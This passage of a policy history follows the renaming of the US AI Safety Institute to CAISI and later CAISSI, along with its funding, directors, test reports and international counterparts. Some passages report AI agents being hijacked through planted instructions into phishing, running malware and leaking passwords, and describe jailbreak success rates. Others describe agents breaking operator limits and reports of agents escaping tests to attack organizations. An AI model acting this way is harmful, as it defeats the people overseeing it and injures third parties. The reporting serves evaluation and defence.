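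Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. It also gives the center responsibilities well beyond the old ones. Under the draft, the center would engage internationally, while under the final text it would guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Axios reported only the draft's general outline, so the draft may have included some of this too.

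The final name dropped both "safety" and "leadership" from the draft. An objection to "safety" alone would not explain this, because deleting that word would have left "Center for AI Leadership", which would have suited a president whose January order was titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. "Standards" is more closely associated with NIST, which had the word in its name from the beginning. Lutnick had also emphasized standards at his confirmation hearing in January, where he praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted the world to follow American standards on AI, as it had in cybersecurity. He is therefore a plausible source for the word, although his staff or NIST's could have suggested it.

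It is less clear who removed "safety". The statement, like NIST's own account, credits Lutnick acting at Trump's direction, and it doesn't mention an earlier version. A White House adviser may have objected to the draft, or Lutnick may have changed his mind after Axios published the name. The draft shows that someone in the administration was still willing to keep the word at the end of May. Anyone arguing that the administration simply banned the word would need to explain why it was still in a draft that late.

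### What the statement offered each audience

Lutnick explained the new center's name in a single page, under a headline that called the center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", whereas Kyle had explained the British name in four texts that emphasized different things for different readers.

The center mainly offered companies convenience. It would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, its agreements would be voluntary, and it would help industry write voluntary standards. OpenAI had asked for much of this in March, in its proposals for Trump's forthcoming AI Action Plan. The company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single "front door" to the federal government and also wanted it to check foreign models for back doors (Lehane, 2025). *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities,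 Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) connects this proposal to the June announcement.

The table compares the institute's earlier work, as Carvão and colleagues and other sources describe it, with OpenAI's proposal and the Commerce Department's statement.

| | Before 2025 | OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 | Commerce statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary, with testing at secure government sites | Voluntary, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
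| Standards | Common measures for frontier AI | Standards for national security risks | Security guidelines and voluntary standards |
| Contact with companies | A consortium and separate agreements | A single "front door" | The "primary point of contact" |
| Foreign models | Not among its core missions | Check for back doors and "malign influence" | Check for backdoors and "malign foreign influence"; track who uses them |
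| Work abroad | Coordinate with partners on reducing risk | Represent American companies in standards bodies | Resist foreign regulation; seek American dominance of standards |
| Discrimination by models | Encouraged as a research subject | Not part of the plan for the institute | No mention |
| Legal protection for companies | None | Shield them from liability and some state laws | No mention |

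The last two columns closely resemble each other, down to the phrase about malign influence. This doesn't prove that Lutnick's staff worked from OpenAI's document, because by the spring of 2025 many people in Washington were worried about DeepSeek and used similar language. Carvão and colleagues counted 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan, so OpenAI also had a lot of competition for the government's attention. But OpenAI was one of only two companies with a testing agreement, and the institute would have struggled to do its work if such companies lost interest.

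OpenAI didn't get everything it wanted. Lehane told Insurance Journal (2025) that companies submitting their models voluntarily could receive liability protection, including protection from state laws. Lutnick couldn't have granted that, because overriding state laws requires an act of Congress, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its document. The center could give companies a single point of contact, but not the legal protection that would have given them the most reason to use it.

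The offer to national-security officials was more specific. The center would lead unclassified evaluations, concentrating on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It would also study the AI systems of America's adversaries and look for hidden malicious behaviour in them. Lutnick said it would work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Limiting the center's role to unclassified evaluations left other agencies free to run the secret ones. Those agencies mostly lacked the center's working relationship with developers, so its role as industry's contact was useful to both audiences.

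Almost anyone could find the phrase "demonstrable risks" agreeable. A sceptic could read it as ruling out speculation about AI escaping human control, which Kyle had discussed at length in Munich but the statement never mentions. A researcher who worries about loss of control could answer that the words "such as" before the three listed risks leave room for others, and try to demonstrate that loss of control is one of them.

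For the White House, the statement included a promise of "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Lutnick also said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which fits the suspicion Ball had described among Republicans. The complaint is odd because the institute had no power to regulate. More oddly still, while announcing a center for standards, Lutnick said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". He then promised that commercial AI would remain secure "to our national security standards". He used "standards" to mean both a burden on innovators and something the center exists to uphold, depending on which reader he was addressing.

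Researchers and civil-society groups got much less. Carvão and colleagues found that almost 94% of civil-society comments on the Action Plan focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. These included requests for things such as redress and democratic oversight, neither of which the statement addresses.

### Functions kept, dropped and added

The center kept the institute's most valuable function, AI safety research under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced these agreements in August 2024 as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. They continued after the renaming, although NIST later renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives. The center also stayed in NIST and continued the institute's work on guidelines and its tests for dangerous abilities. Nextgov's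 *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described much of the June announcement as a continuation of the institute's work.

The public description no longer mentioned discrimination by AI models or watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that people can identify it. The revised agreements had already removed discrimination in March, while Kelly had presented watermarking as a focus of the institute in March 2024. NIST had studied bias in facial recognition for decades before the institute existed, so its other laboratories could have continued some of the work on discrimination. But Lutnick didn't say in his statement who would take over that work, whereas the British government told Parliament who would take over the subject of bias.

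The study of foreign models was the largest addition. In June 2025 the Commerce Department also gave the center a diplomatic role, which partly continued the institute's earlier work. Nextgov notes that under Kelly the institute had already talked to allied countries about a level playing field for companies operating abroad. Those talks were part of a wider effort to cooperate on risk. The department kept the part that helped American companies and told the center to oppose regulation that some of the same allies were introducing.

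### Tests of Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave the center many assignments. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from that December, reports seventeen, ranging from research on AI security to analysis of global competition. One was to publish evaluations of the leading Chinese models.

The first of these evaluations appeared on 30 September. The center used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

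The gap was much wider in the security tests. In one set, the center tried to hijack AI agents, which means planting instructions in material, such as an email, that an agent will read while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. The center also tried a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's training to refuse it. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

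A third group of tests measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. No standard test for Chinese censorship existed, so the center wrote its own set of politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models repeated such claims four times as often as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, and 2% to 3% for the American models. In English, DeepSeek's rate was therefore closer to double the American rate.

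Lutnick drew much stronger conclusions in the announcement, saying that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of three models from one Chinese company can't support that claim about foreign AI in general, which includes French and Canadian models. A model that performs worse may also still be safe to use.

The finding on cost became broader as people repeated it. One American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5-mini. NIST's summary used the plural "comparable U.S. models" in its heading for this result, and Tom's Hardware then reported that American models in general cost around 35% less to run.

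Eric Hartford, an open-source developer, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He objected that there was no evidence of back doors, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's models. NIST's key findings don't claim there was, which weakens his objection. They concern how easily an outside attacker could misuse the models, and the stolen passwords came from hijacked agents in a simulation. Hartford's criticism of the presentation is stronger, because a reader who saw only Lutnick's remarks would probably have expected something more sinister than a model that is poor at refusing harmful requests.

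Tom's Hardware made the milder point that other benchmarks might give different results. This matters most for the tests the center designed itself, some of which it keeps private, so outsiders can't check whether the questions were fair. The censorship test covered only Beijing's claims, so it could not have shown whether any of the models favoured another government's.

The center's second evaluation is some evidence of independence. In November 2025 the center tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American models. NIST reported that, on an expanded version of the censorship test, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and was "minimally censored" in Spanish and Arabic. The center would have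 had little reason to publish the Spanish and Arabic results if it had wanted only to frighten people away from Chinese AI.

In Carpenter's terms, the evaluations probably helped the center's technical reputation, because they showed that its staff could run a large, demanding set of tests. Its procedural reputation was at greater risk, because the government had ordered it to publish on one country's models and the cabinet secretary who oversaw it announced the result as a national victory. Readers who trust the measurements may still wonder whether the center would publish equally bad results for an American model, especially when it depends on American developers' goodwill for any access to their models.

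The December recruitment page suggests that the audience the center cared about most by then was the rest of the government. It mentions close partnerships with the intelligence agencies and "a premier reputation within the U.S. government". Many of the listed projects are ones a safety institute might have done, including tests of jailbreaks, hidden back doors and AI agents. The only bias listed is "foreign political bias". The center also planned a new use for uplift studies, measuring how much AI raises productivity.

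### Who was managing the reputation?

The command explanation has more support here than in Britain. A cabinet secretary announced the name a few months after a change of president and said he was acting at the President's direction. The institute had no permanent director at the time. Its last one, Kelly, had not prepared for the change, since she still looked forward to progress in "the science of AI safety" in her farewell post in February. The revised research agreements are the only sign that anyone at NIST adopted the new language before the renaming, and they followed a presidential order.

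But a presidential command alone doesn't fully explain the content of the change. If the president had wanted only to erase his predecessor's work, he could have closed the institute, and if he had only disliked the word "safety", he wouldn't have needed six new paragraphs about the center's functions. Those functions seem chosen to make the center useful to particular groups. Companies had asked for a single point of contact, security officials wanted to know about Chinese models, and Obernolte's bill shows that some legislators had been looking for a more acceptable name since 2024.

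Lutnick may have been managing the institute's reputation himself. The institute gave his department a role in AI policy that it would otherwise have had to leave to the White House and the Pentagon. A former senior Commerce official told Axios in February that cutting the institute would hurt Lutnick's chances of "having a seat at the table". If so, he presented the institute to the White House as something the President could be proud of, and its usefulness strengthened his position. This would also explain why he emphasized the DeepSeek results so heavily. This account is an inference from his interests and public statements, since nobody has produced a memo in which he explains his reasons.

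The task explanation is also stronger here than in Britain. The British institute mostly continued its existing research, whereas the American center took on foreign models and trade diplomacy and published its first evaluation of a Chinese model within four months. But the work changed with the name or after it, and much of the new work came from the Action Plan in July, so the renaming was more an announcement of a new task than a description of one already under way.

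The evidence suggests that a political principal imposed the name and chose it largely for its effect on audiences the institute needed. Carpenter's theory explains well why a name would be chosen for its audiences, but it explains less well why a principal would impose it, because in the theory an agency's own officials usually build its reputation. Here those officials were either absent or silent.

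### Did the new name save the institute?

A defender of the change could argue that the institute would otherwise have been abolished. The administration had shut it out of the Paris summit and nearly dismissed most of its staff, and a former official described the new government as "allergic" to the word "safety". Four months later the institute had a new name and a place in the President's plans. If it had to change its name to survive, the change served its earlier supporters well, because it kept the testing agreements and the people who knew how to use them.

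The dates don't fit this argument well. The institute was in the most danger in February, and by early March it had escaped the layoffs under its old name. The CHIPS offices lost 42 people even though they didn't have "safety" in their name, which suggests that DOGE was using other criteria. As late as 29 May, someone in the administration was still planning to announce a name that included "safety", so the word alone can't have been enough to doom the institute.

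The argument could still hold in at least two ways. Officials might have promised a new identity in February or March in return for keeping the institute's staff, and taken until June to agree on the wording. The revised research agreements, which went out at about the time of the layoffs, would fit such a bargain. Alternatively, the institute may have remained at risk after the layoffs. Axios noted in its report on the draft name that Trump had proposed deep budget cuts across the government, including at NIST, and an agency without a statute is easy to leave out of a budget.

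A budget or reorganization plan from the spring of 2025 that closed the institute, followed by a later version that kept it under a new name, would come close to proving that the new name helped it survive. So would testimony from someone who took part in the decision, particularly an official who had wanted to close the institute and explained what changed their mind. If the administration closed most of the small technical offices that kept their Biden-era names and spared most of the otherwise similar offices that changed theirs, the name probably mattered.

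Without that evidence, there are other good explanations for the institute's survival. Lutnick had praised NIST's AI work before he took office. The largest AI companies and senators from both parties wanted the institute to continue. In the statement MacKenzie published, Carson credited this bipartisan and industry support with keeping the mission alive. That explanation fits the order of events better than the idea that a new name rescued it.

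The new name may have had the more modest effect of making the center easier for the White House to use. Seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, Trump's staff could assign it seventeen jobs without seeming to endorse a Biden project. Those assignments and the functions listed in the June statement gave other parts of the government reasons to want the center, whatever its name. When the administration changed the name again in autumn 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeated the June list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

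## The US center in 2026 and its third name

The American center began 2026 with seventeen tasks from Trump's Action Plan and little money to do them. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year, no more than the center had as a new institute in 2024. That is an average of at most about $590,000 per task.

The center still took on new work. NIST lists an agreement to help the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, evaluate AI systems before agencies buy them, and an April test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. A year after Lutnick took "safety" out of its name, the center also signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Previously only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to such tests.

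### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns became the center's director in April. According to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Hill, CNBC and Reuters, the White House pushed him out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though The Hill reported that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became the center's acting director while still running the rest of NIST.

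The successful agencies Carpenter studied had leaders who stayed for years and became known for their cause, such as Wiley on food and Pinchot on forests. The center had nobody in a position to do that. Burns's removal also makes recruitment harder. Most people who know how to test the newest models learned it at the companies that build them, so the center has fewer good candidates if a director can lose the job over ties to one of the largest companies. A researcher thinking of leaving Anthropic for the government would certainly have noticed the dismissal, although a single case during a political quarrel doesn't establish a rule.

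In May, NIST took "safety" out of the name of its AI consortium, eleven months after the word disappeared from the center's name. NIST announced that the consortium would focus on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on how to measure and evaluate AI. NIST had already told members in March 2025 to drop "AI safety" from their research objectives, so the new name mostly reflected an earlier change in the work, which fits the task explanation fairly well.

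### Review before release

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a way to examine powerful AI models before their release. The full text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
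2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is powerful enough to be a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

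Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The cut to 30 is a slightly smaller concession than it looks, because the period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The government still can't wait as the FDA can, because the developer chooses the release date.

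The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence for new models. But the US government also put stronger pressure on developers in 2026, when it blocked Anthropic from giving its latest models to foreign nationals.

The order never mentions the center. It requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, and leaves the main decision to the NSA. A year earlier, Lutnick had called the center industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. A reasonable explanation for the omission is that Lutnick had limited the center to leading unclassified evaluations, and the new tests were classified. They also covered only hacking, so the center's work on chemistry and biology was unaffected. But the center was becoming less distinctive, because the NSA would now test unreleased models too.

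In July, the White House again did not name the center among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, PYMNTS noted. Gold Eagle seems to be the clearinghouse that the June order called for. The words "innovation" and "standards" had made the center more acceptable to the White House in 2025, but a year later the administration was giving the most prominent new security work to agencies with "security" in their names and much larger budgets.

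### The case for more money

Three weeks after the order, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Jay Obernolte's bill to put the center into law. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, Roll Call reported. The new name replaces "standards" with "security", the word Britain chose, and keeps the initials CAISI.

The bill would also authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for everything the bill would require of the center. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but was anxious not to endanger the bill.

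ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the center's $10 million at about one eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Obernolte's bill would raise the American budget to a quarter of the British one, while his amendment would have taken it past the British figure. The center has much less to spend on testing than the British institute, although far more leading AI developers are within US jurisdiction and it therefore has more to test domestically.

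OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company had proposed in 2025 that the center become its single point of contact with the government, and it still had its own reasons to want the center well funded. A voluntary tester with enough staff can finish before a launch, and a government that trusts the tests may see less need for licences. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, on a broader bill that would write the center into law and override many state AI laws, as OpenAI had wanted since 2025.

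Support from a company the center tests would normally raise doubts about the center's independence. The committee's vote makes this less worrying, because legislators from both parties reached a similar conclusion. This support suggests that the center had acquired something like Carpenter's coalition of esteem. The coalition was much narrower than the Post Office's, consisting mostly of people who followed AI policy professionally, and it had enough influence to get a bill through committee but not to stop the White House from removing a director.

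### The missing test reports

Sometime in the summer, the center stopped publishing reports on how individual AI models performed in its tests. Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News.

The last test report that NIST lists on the center's page concerns GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The center continued to publish other work during the halt. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing guidance on AI incidents, and on 24 November it released its draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The Associated Press wrote on 8 November that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which was too broad, because the center was still publishing advice on how to test models and had stopped publishing only the results of its tests.

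Nobody has explained the change publicly. One possible reason is that the center has no permanent director and may hesitate to issue reports on named models, which can have commercial and diplomatic consequences. Raman could have approved the reports, though, as NIST presumably approved the guidance. The June order may also have encouraged secrecy, since it promised developers confidentiality and made nondisclosure rules a condition of the government's access to their models. That would explain silence about unreleased American models but not about GLM-5.2's successors, which anyone can download if Z.ai releases them in the same way.

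Some critics suspect that the White House wants to protect American companies from bad results, but that alone wouldn't explain why the reports on Chinese models stopped too. Lutnick had used the DeepSeek tests to proclaim American dominance, and the administration could have let those reports continue. A general loss of capacity or a new rule for all test results fits the evidence better, but the center could easily announce either one and hasn't.

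The center's silence harms its procedural reputation, whatever the cause. Legislators supported the center unanimously in June, and two months later Congress wanted to know what it was doing. Legislators can judge a testing body by its published tests, by what companies say about it or by its name, but they can learn much about the quality of its work only from the tests.

### How AI became "super intelligence"

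The third name came from President Trump's campaign to rename AI itself. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made AI sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", and that the resulting order mentions no other consultation. Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), on 29 September, a week after the speech.

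The order requires every department and agency to replace "AI" with "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and job titles. It exempts existing regulations, contracts and grants, as well as statutes, which only Congress can change. It defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals that people set. This definition is broad enough to include spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a better one for Congress.

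Researchers use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a hypothetical system that outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field, and many use the word mainly to discuss whether people could control such a system. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), an opinion piece by Jason Blazakis, argues that Trump had therefore entered a dispute about whether AI leads to utopia or disaster. Optimists associate the word with the promise of rapid scientific progress, and pessimists with the threat of human extinction.

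The center's third name, "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence," is alarming if "super intelligence" means what researchers mean by it, because the name then suggests a body that helps build what many safety researchers most fear. Under the government's definition, the name describes the same office as before. In December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. If a ban used the government's definition, it would cover most of the software on a modern phone.

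Trump has used the term in both senses. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that on 4 December he described the technology as possibly "too super" and added that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". Earlier he had called people who kept using the old term "the enemy".

### A test of the command explanation

The 2025 American renaming was hard to interpret because Lutnick's choice served both the President's wishes and the center's needs. The 2026 order makes it easier to separate the two because it applied to agencies with very different work and audiences. If the center had changed its name to improve its own standing, the Pentagon would have had no particular reason to do the same within a few weeks.

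| Body | Main work | Name before the order | Name after it | In use by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's center | Testing models and writing guidance | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | 12 October |
| NSA's security center | Advice on protecting AI systems | AI Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center | 16 October |
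| The Pentagon's AI office | AI tools for the armed forces | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Super Intelligence Office | 13 November |

The center had its new name by 12 October, when the British institute used it in a paper on best practice. NSA (2026) used its own new name four days later. The White House had posted the order late in the afternoon of 29 September, and by the following afternoon NIST had retitled its main page on AI, which dates from 2017 and now appears as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017).

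*Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gave the President's direction as its reason for the change and promised that existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". Three offices with little else in common therefore adopted a word the President had chosen, while carrying on with their work. Trump had already renamed the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense in much the same way. The command explanation predicts all of this, and it explains the timing without reference to the center's work or its standing with any of its audiences.

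Reputation still mattered, but the reputation at stake was the technology's. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". The White House presented both the new term and a voluntary safety pact with technology companies on the same day. Stanciuc reports that the pages of the order Trump posted carried his signature and those of six industry leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The signatures show that the companies were willing to accept the term in public, but they are poor evidence that any company had wanted it, since refusing to sign at a White House event would have been awkward.

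The order also left the center a small choice in its new name. Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the second name would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation, or CSISI. Someone instead reversed "standards" and "innovation" and added "Advancing", which supplies the missing A and makes the acronym CAISSI. That is one letter longer than CAISI and probably pronounced the same way. If names carry some of an agency's reputation, as Teodoro and An's experiments suggest, keeping the acronym similar was a sensible way to preserve a little of it. It isn't known whether NIST's staff or a political appointee thought of the name.

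Other agencies followed the order less carefully. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure the AI supply chain, announces an effort on "Super Intelligence" but then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 research projects in one Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their titles. The center's own page lists a blog post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations" and still refers to the "Department of Defense", another term the President has replaced. But the center's new documents remove "AI" thoroughly, even from the series label. NIST guides from earlier in 2026 had numbers such as NIST AI 800-4, whereas the November draft is NIST SP 2400-801.

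The center had no statute and no permanent director, so it had good reason to comply fully with a president who had mentioned enemies. Officials outside his control did not have to comply. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies on 30 September to continue using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for systems close to real superintelligence. If Congress passed Obernolte's bill in its June form, the law would restore "AI" to the center's name, and the President could not remove it with another order.

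The Pentagon's case also shows that programmes can continue under a new name while the public learns less about them. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Office's redesigned website listed only two officials, while earlier versions named more. Spokespeople wouldn't confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, its main software for battlefield intelligence and command. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior jobs were unfilled, so the office may have had fewer names to list. The new term can't have caused the center's loss of openness, because its test reports stopped before Trump proposed the term.

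### One project under three names

The partnership with Scale AI best shows what survived. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the idea came from conversations with the AI Safety Institute when it was first established. Their February 2025 agreement outlasted both renamings, and Scale published its chemistry test, DualChem, on 28 October 2026, about a month after Trump's order.

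DualChem could easily have been a project of the original institute. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse questions that carried high risk and little benefit, and to answer more readily when the reverse was true, but they found no such pattern. Earlier officials would have called this failure to weigh risk against benefit a safety problem, while later ones would have called it a risk to national security.

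The partnership is limited evidence, because one partner is a company that would like more such work. Fenkell described it as a possible "blueprint" for tests in other fields. Scale also published the benchmark itself, while the center was not releasing its own test results. But the center's work with the British institute also continued. NIST records a joint pre-release test under the first name, and the two bodies did further work together under the second.

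Concern about losing control of AI became more explicit under the third name. Lutnick's 2025 statement did not mention it, but *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is entirely about it. The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break the limits its operator set, although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. A foreign hacker taking over the agent would not count. Two security agencies and a center for standards wrote the document, but by the engineers' distinction it is guidance on safety.

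The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, in five stages from preparation to reporting. They include testing whether monitoring works, shutting down an agent that misbehaves, and checking that it can be contained before restarting it. The last two are notifying the government and sharing information with the public. AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked real organizations that summer, so officials probably needed such guidance regardless of the center's name. The center no longer publishes its test results, which makes its advice on openness less persuasive.

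### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center, and the report doesn't identify the office.

Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings, including those on hacking and biological weapons, to suit technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The fear has some basis, since the White House had already removed one director over his ties to a company.

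Others think the center could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. FEMA is a good precedent, since its director reported directly to the president in the agency's best years. Distance from the White House had also hurt the center in 2026, when the June order and Gold Eagle both passed it over. Trump had just asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" and would need some way to check whether they were doing it, but his administration hadn't announced one. The center would be an obvious choice, since it had testing agreements with four of the six companies whose leaders signed on 29 September. However, Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, which could take the work instead.

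However, FEMA's link to the president was formal and well known, and James Lee Witt had separately won over the congressional committees. An informal arrangement leaves Congress with no written instruction to ask about, and an acting director with another full-time job is in a weak position to refuse a request. The missing test reports make this more serious, because without regularly published results, outsiders can't compare the center's tests with other people's and notice if it begins to go easy on favoured companies.

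The critics' fear and the supporters' hope could both be right, since a White House that finds the center useful might give it more money and also expect more control over what it publishes. A larger budget would therefore be weak evidence of the center's independence, much weaker than a public report that embarrassed one of the six companies.

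## The international network and the institutes that kept the word safety

There is no way to know how the British and American institutes would have fared in 2025 under their old names. But several other governments had set up similar bodies, and most of them kept "safety" in the name while working with both Britain and the United States. If an institute needed a new name to stay credible with ministers, companies and security officials, the bodies that kept "safety" should have lost credibility.

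Cavanaugh and Camilleri count such organizations in ten other countries, many of which had British help. The table lists the main ones and, where there is one, a recent use of the name in brackets. The founding dates for the Canadian, French and EU organizations come from Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

| | Host | Founded | Original name | Current name | Change of government since |
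|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Economy ministry and Digital Agency | February 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute | Same (October 2026) | New prime ministers, same party |
| European Union | European Commission | May 2024 | AI Office | Same (August 2026) | Same Commission president |
| Singapore | Digital ministry | May 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute, formed from the Digital Trust Centre | Same (July 2026) | None |
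| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Same (April 2026) | New prime minister, same party |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | November 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Same (October 2026) | Opposition won the presidency in June 2025 |
| India | Electronics and IT ministry | January 2025 | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Same | None |
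| France | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | January 2025 | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Same | New prime ministers, same president |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025 | Australian AI Safety Institute | Same | None |
| Germany | Digital ministry, using staff from two regulators | Decided June 2026 | AI Safety and Security Institute | Same (August 2026) | None |

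The French and EU bodies never had "safety" in their names. France founded INESIA two weeks before Kyle's speech in Munich, and its name combined evaluation with *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security. The Center for AI Policy points out that few languages besides English separate the two ideas, so some of the names in the table are less deliberate than they look in translation. Japan is an exception because its institute's Japanese name spells the English word "safety" phonetically, and Japanese officials use the borrowed word "security" for something different.

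### How the network dropped "safety"

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They first met that November in San Francisco. In their mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, they described themselves as technical organizations that aimed to "advance AI safety", explain the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to minimize harm.

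By the following summer, Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that the changes had stirred speculation about the network's direction. The members met in Vancouver in July and discussed renaming the network to follow the two countries, but some objected and the proposal failed. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, gave this account in Yoo's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (2025). He also said that the members had agreed to keep working together despite their governments' differences, and that Britain would take over leadership of the network from the United States after November.

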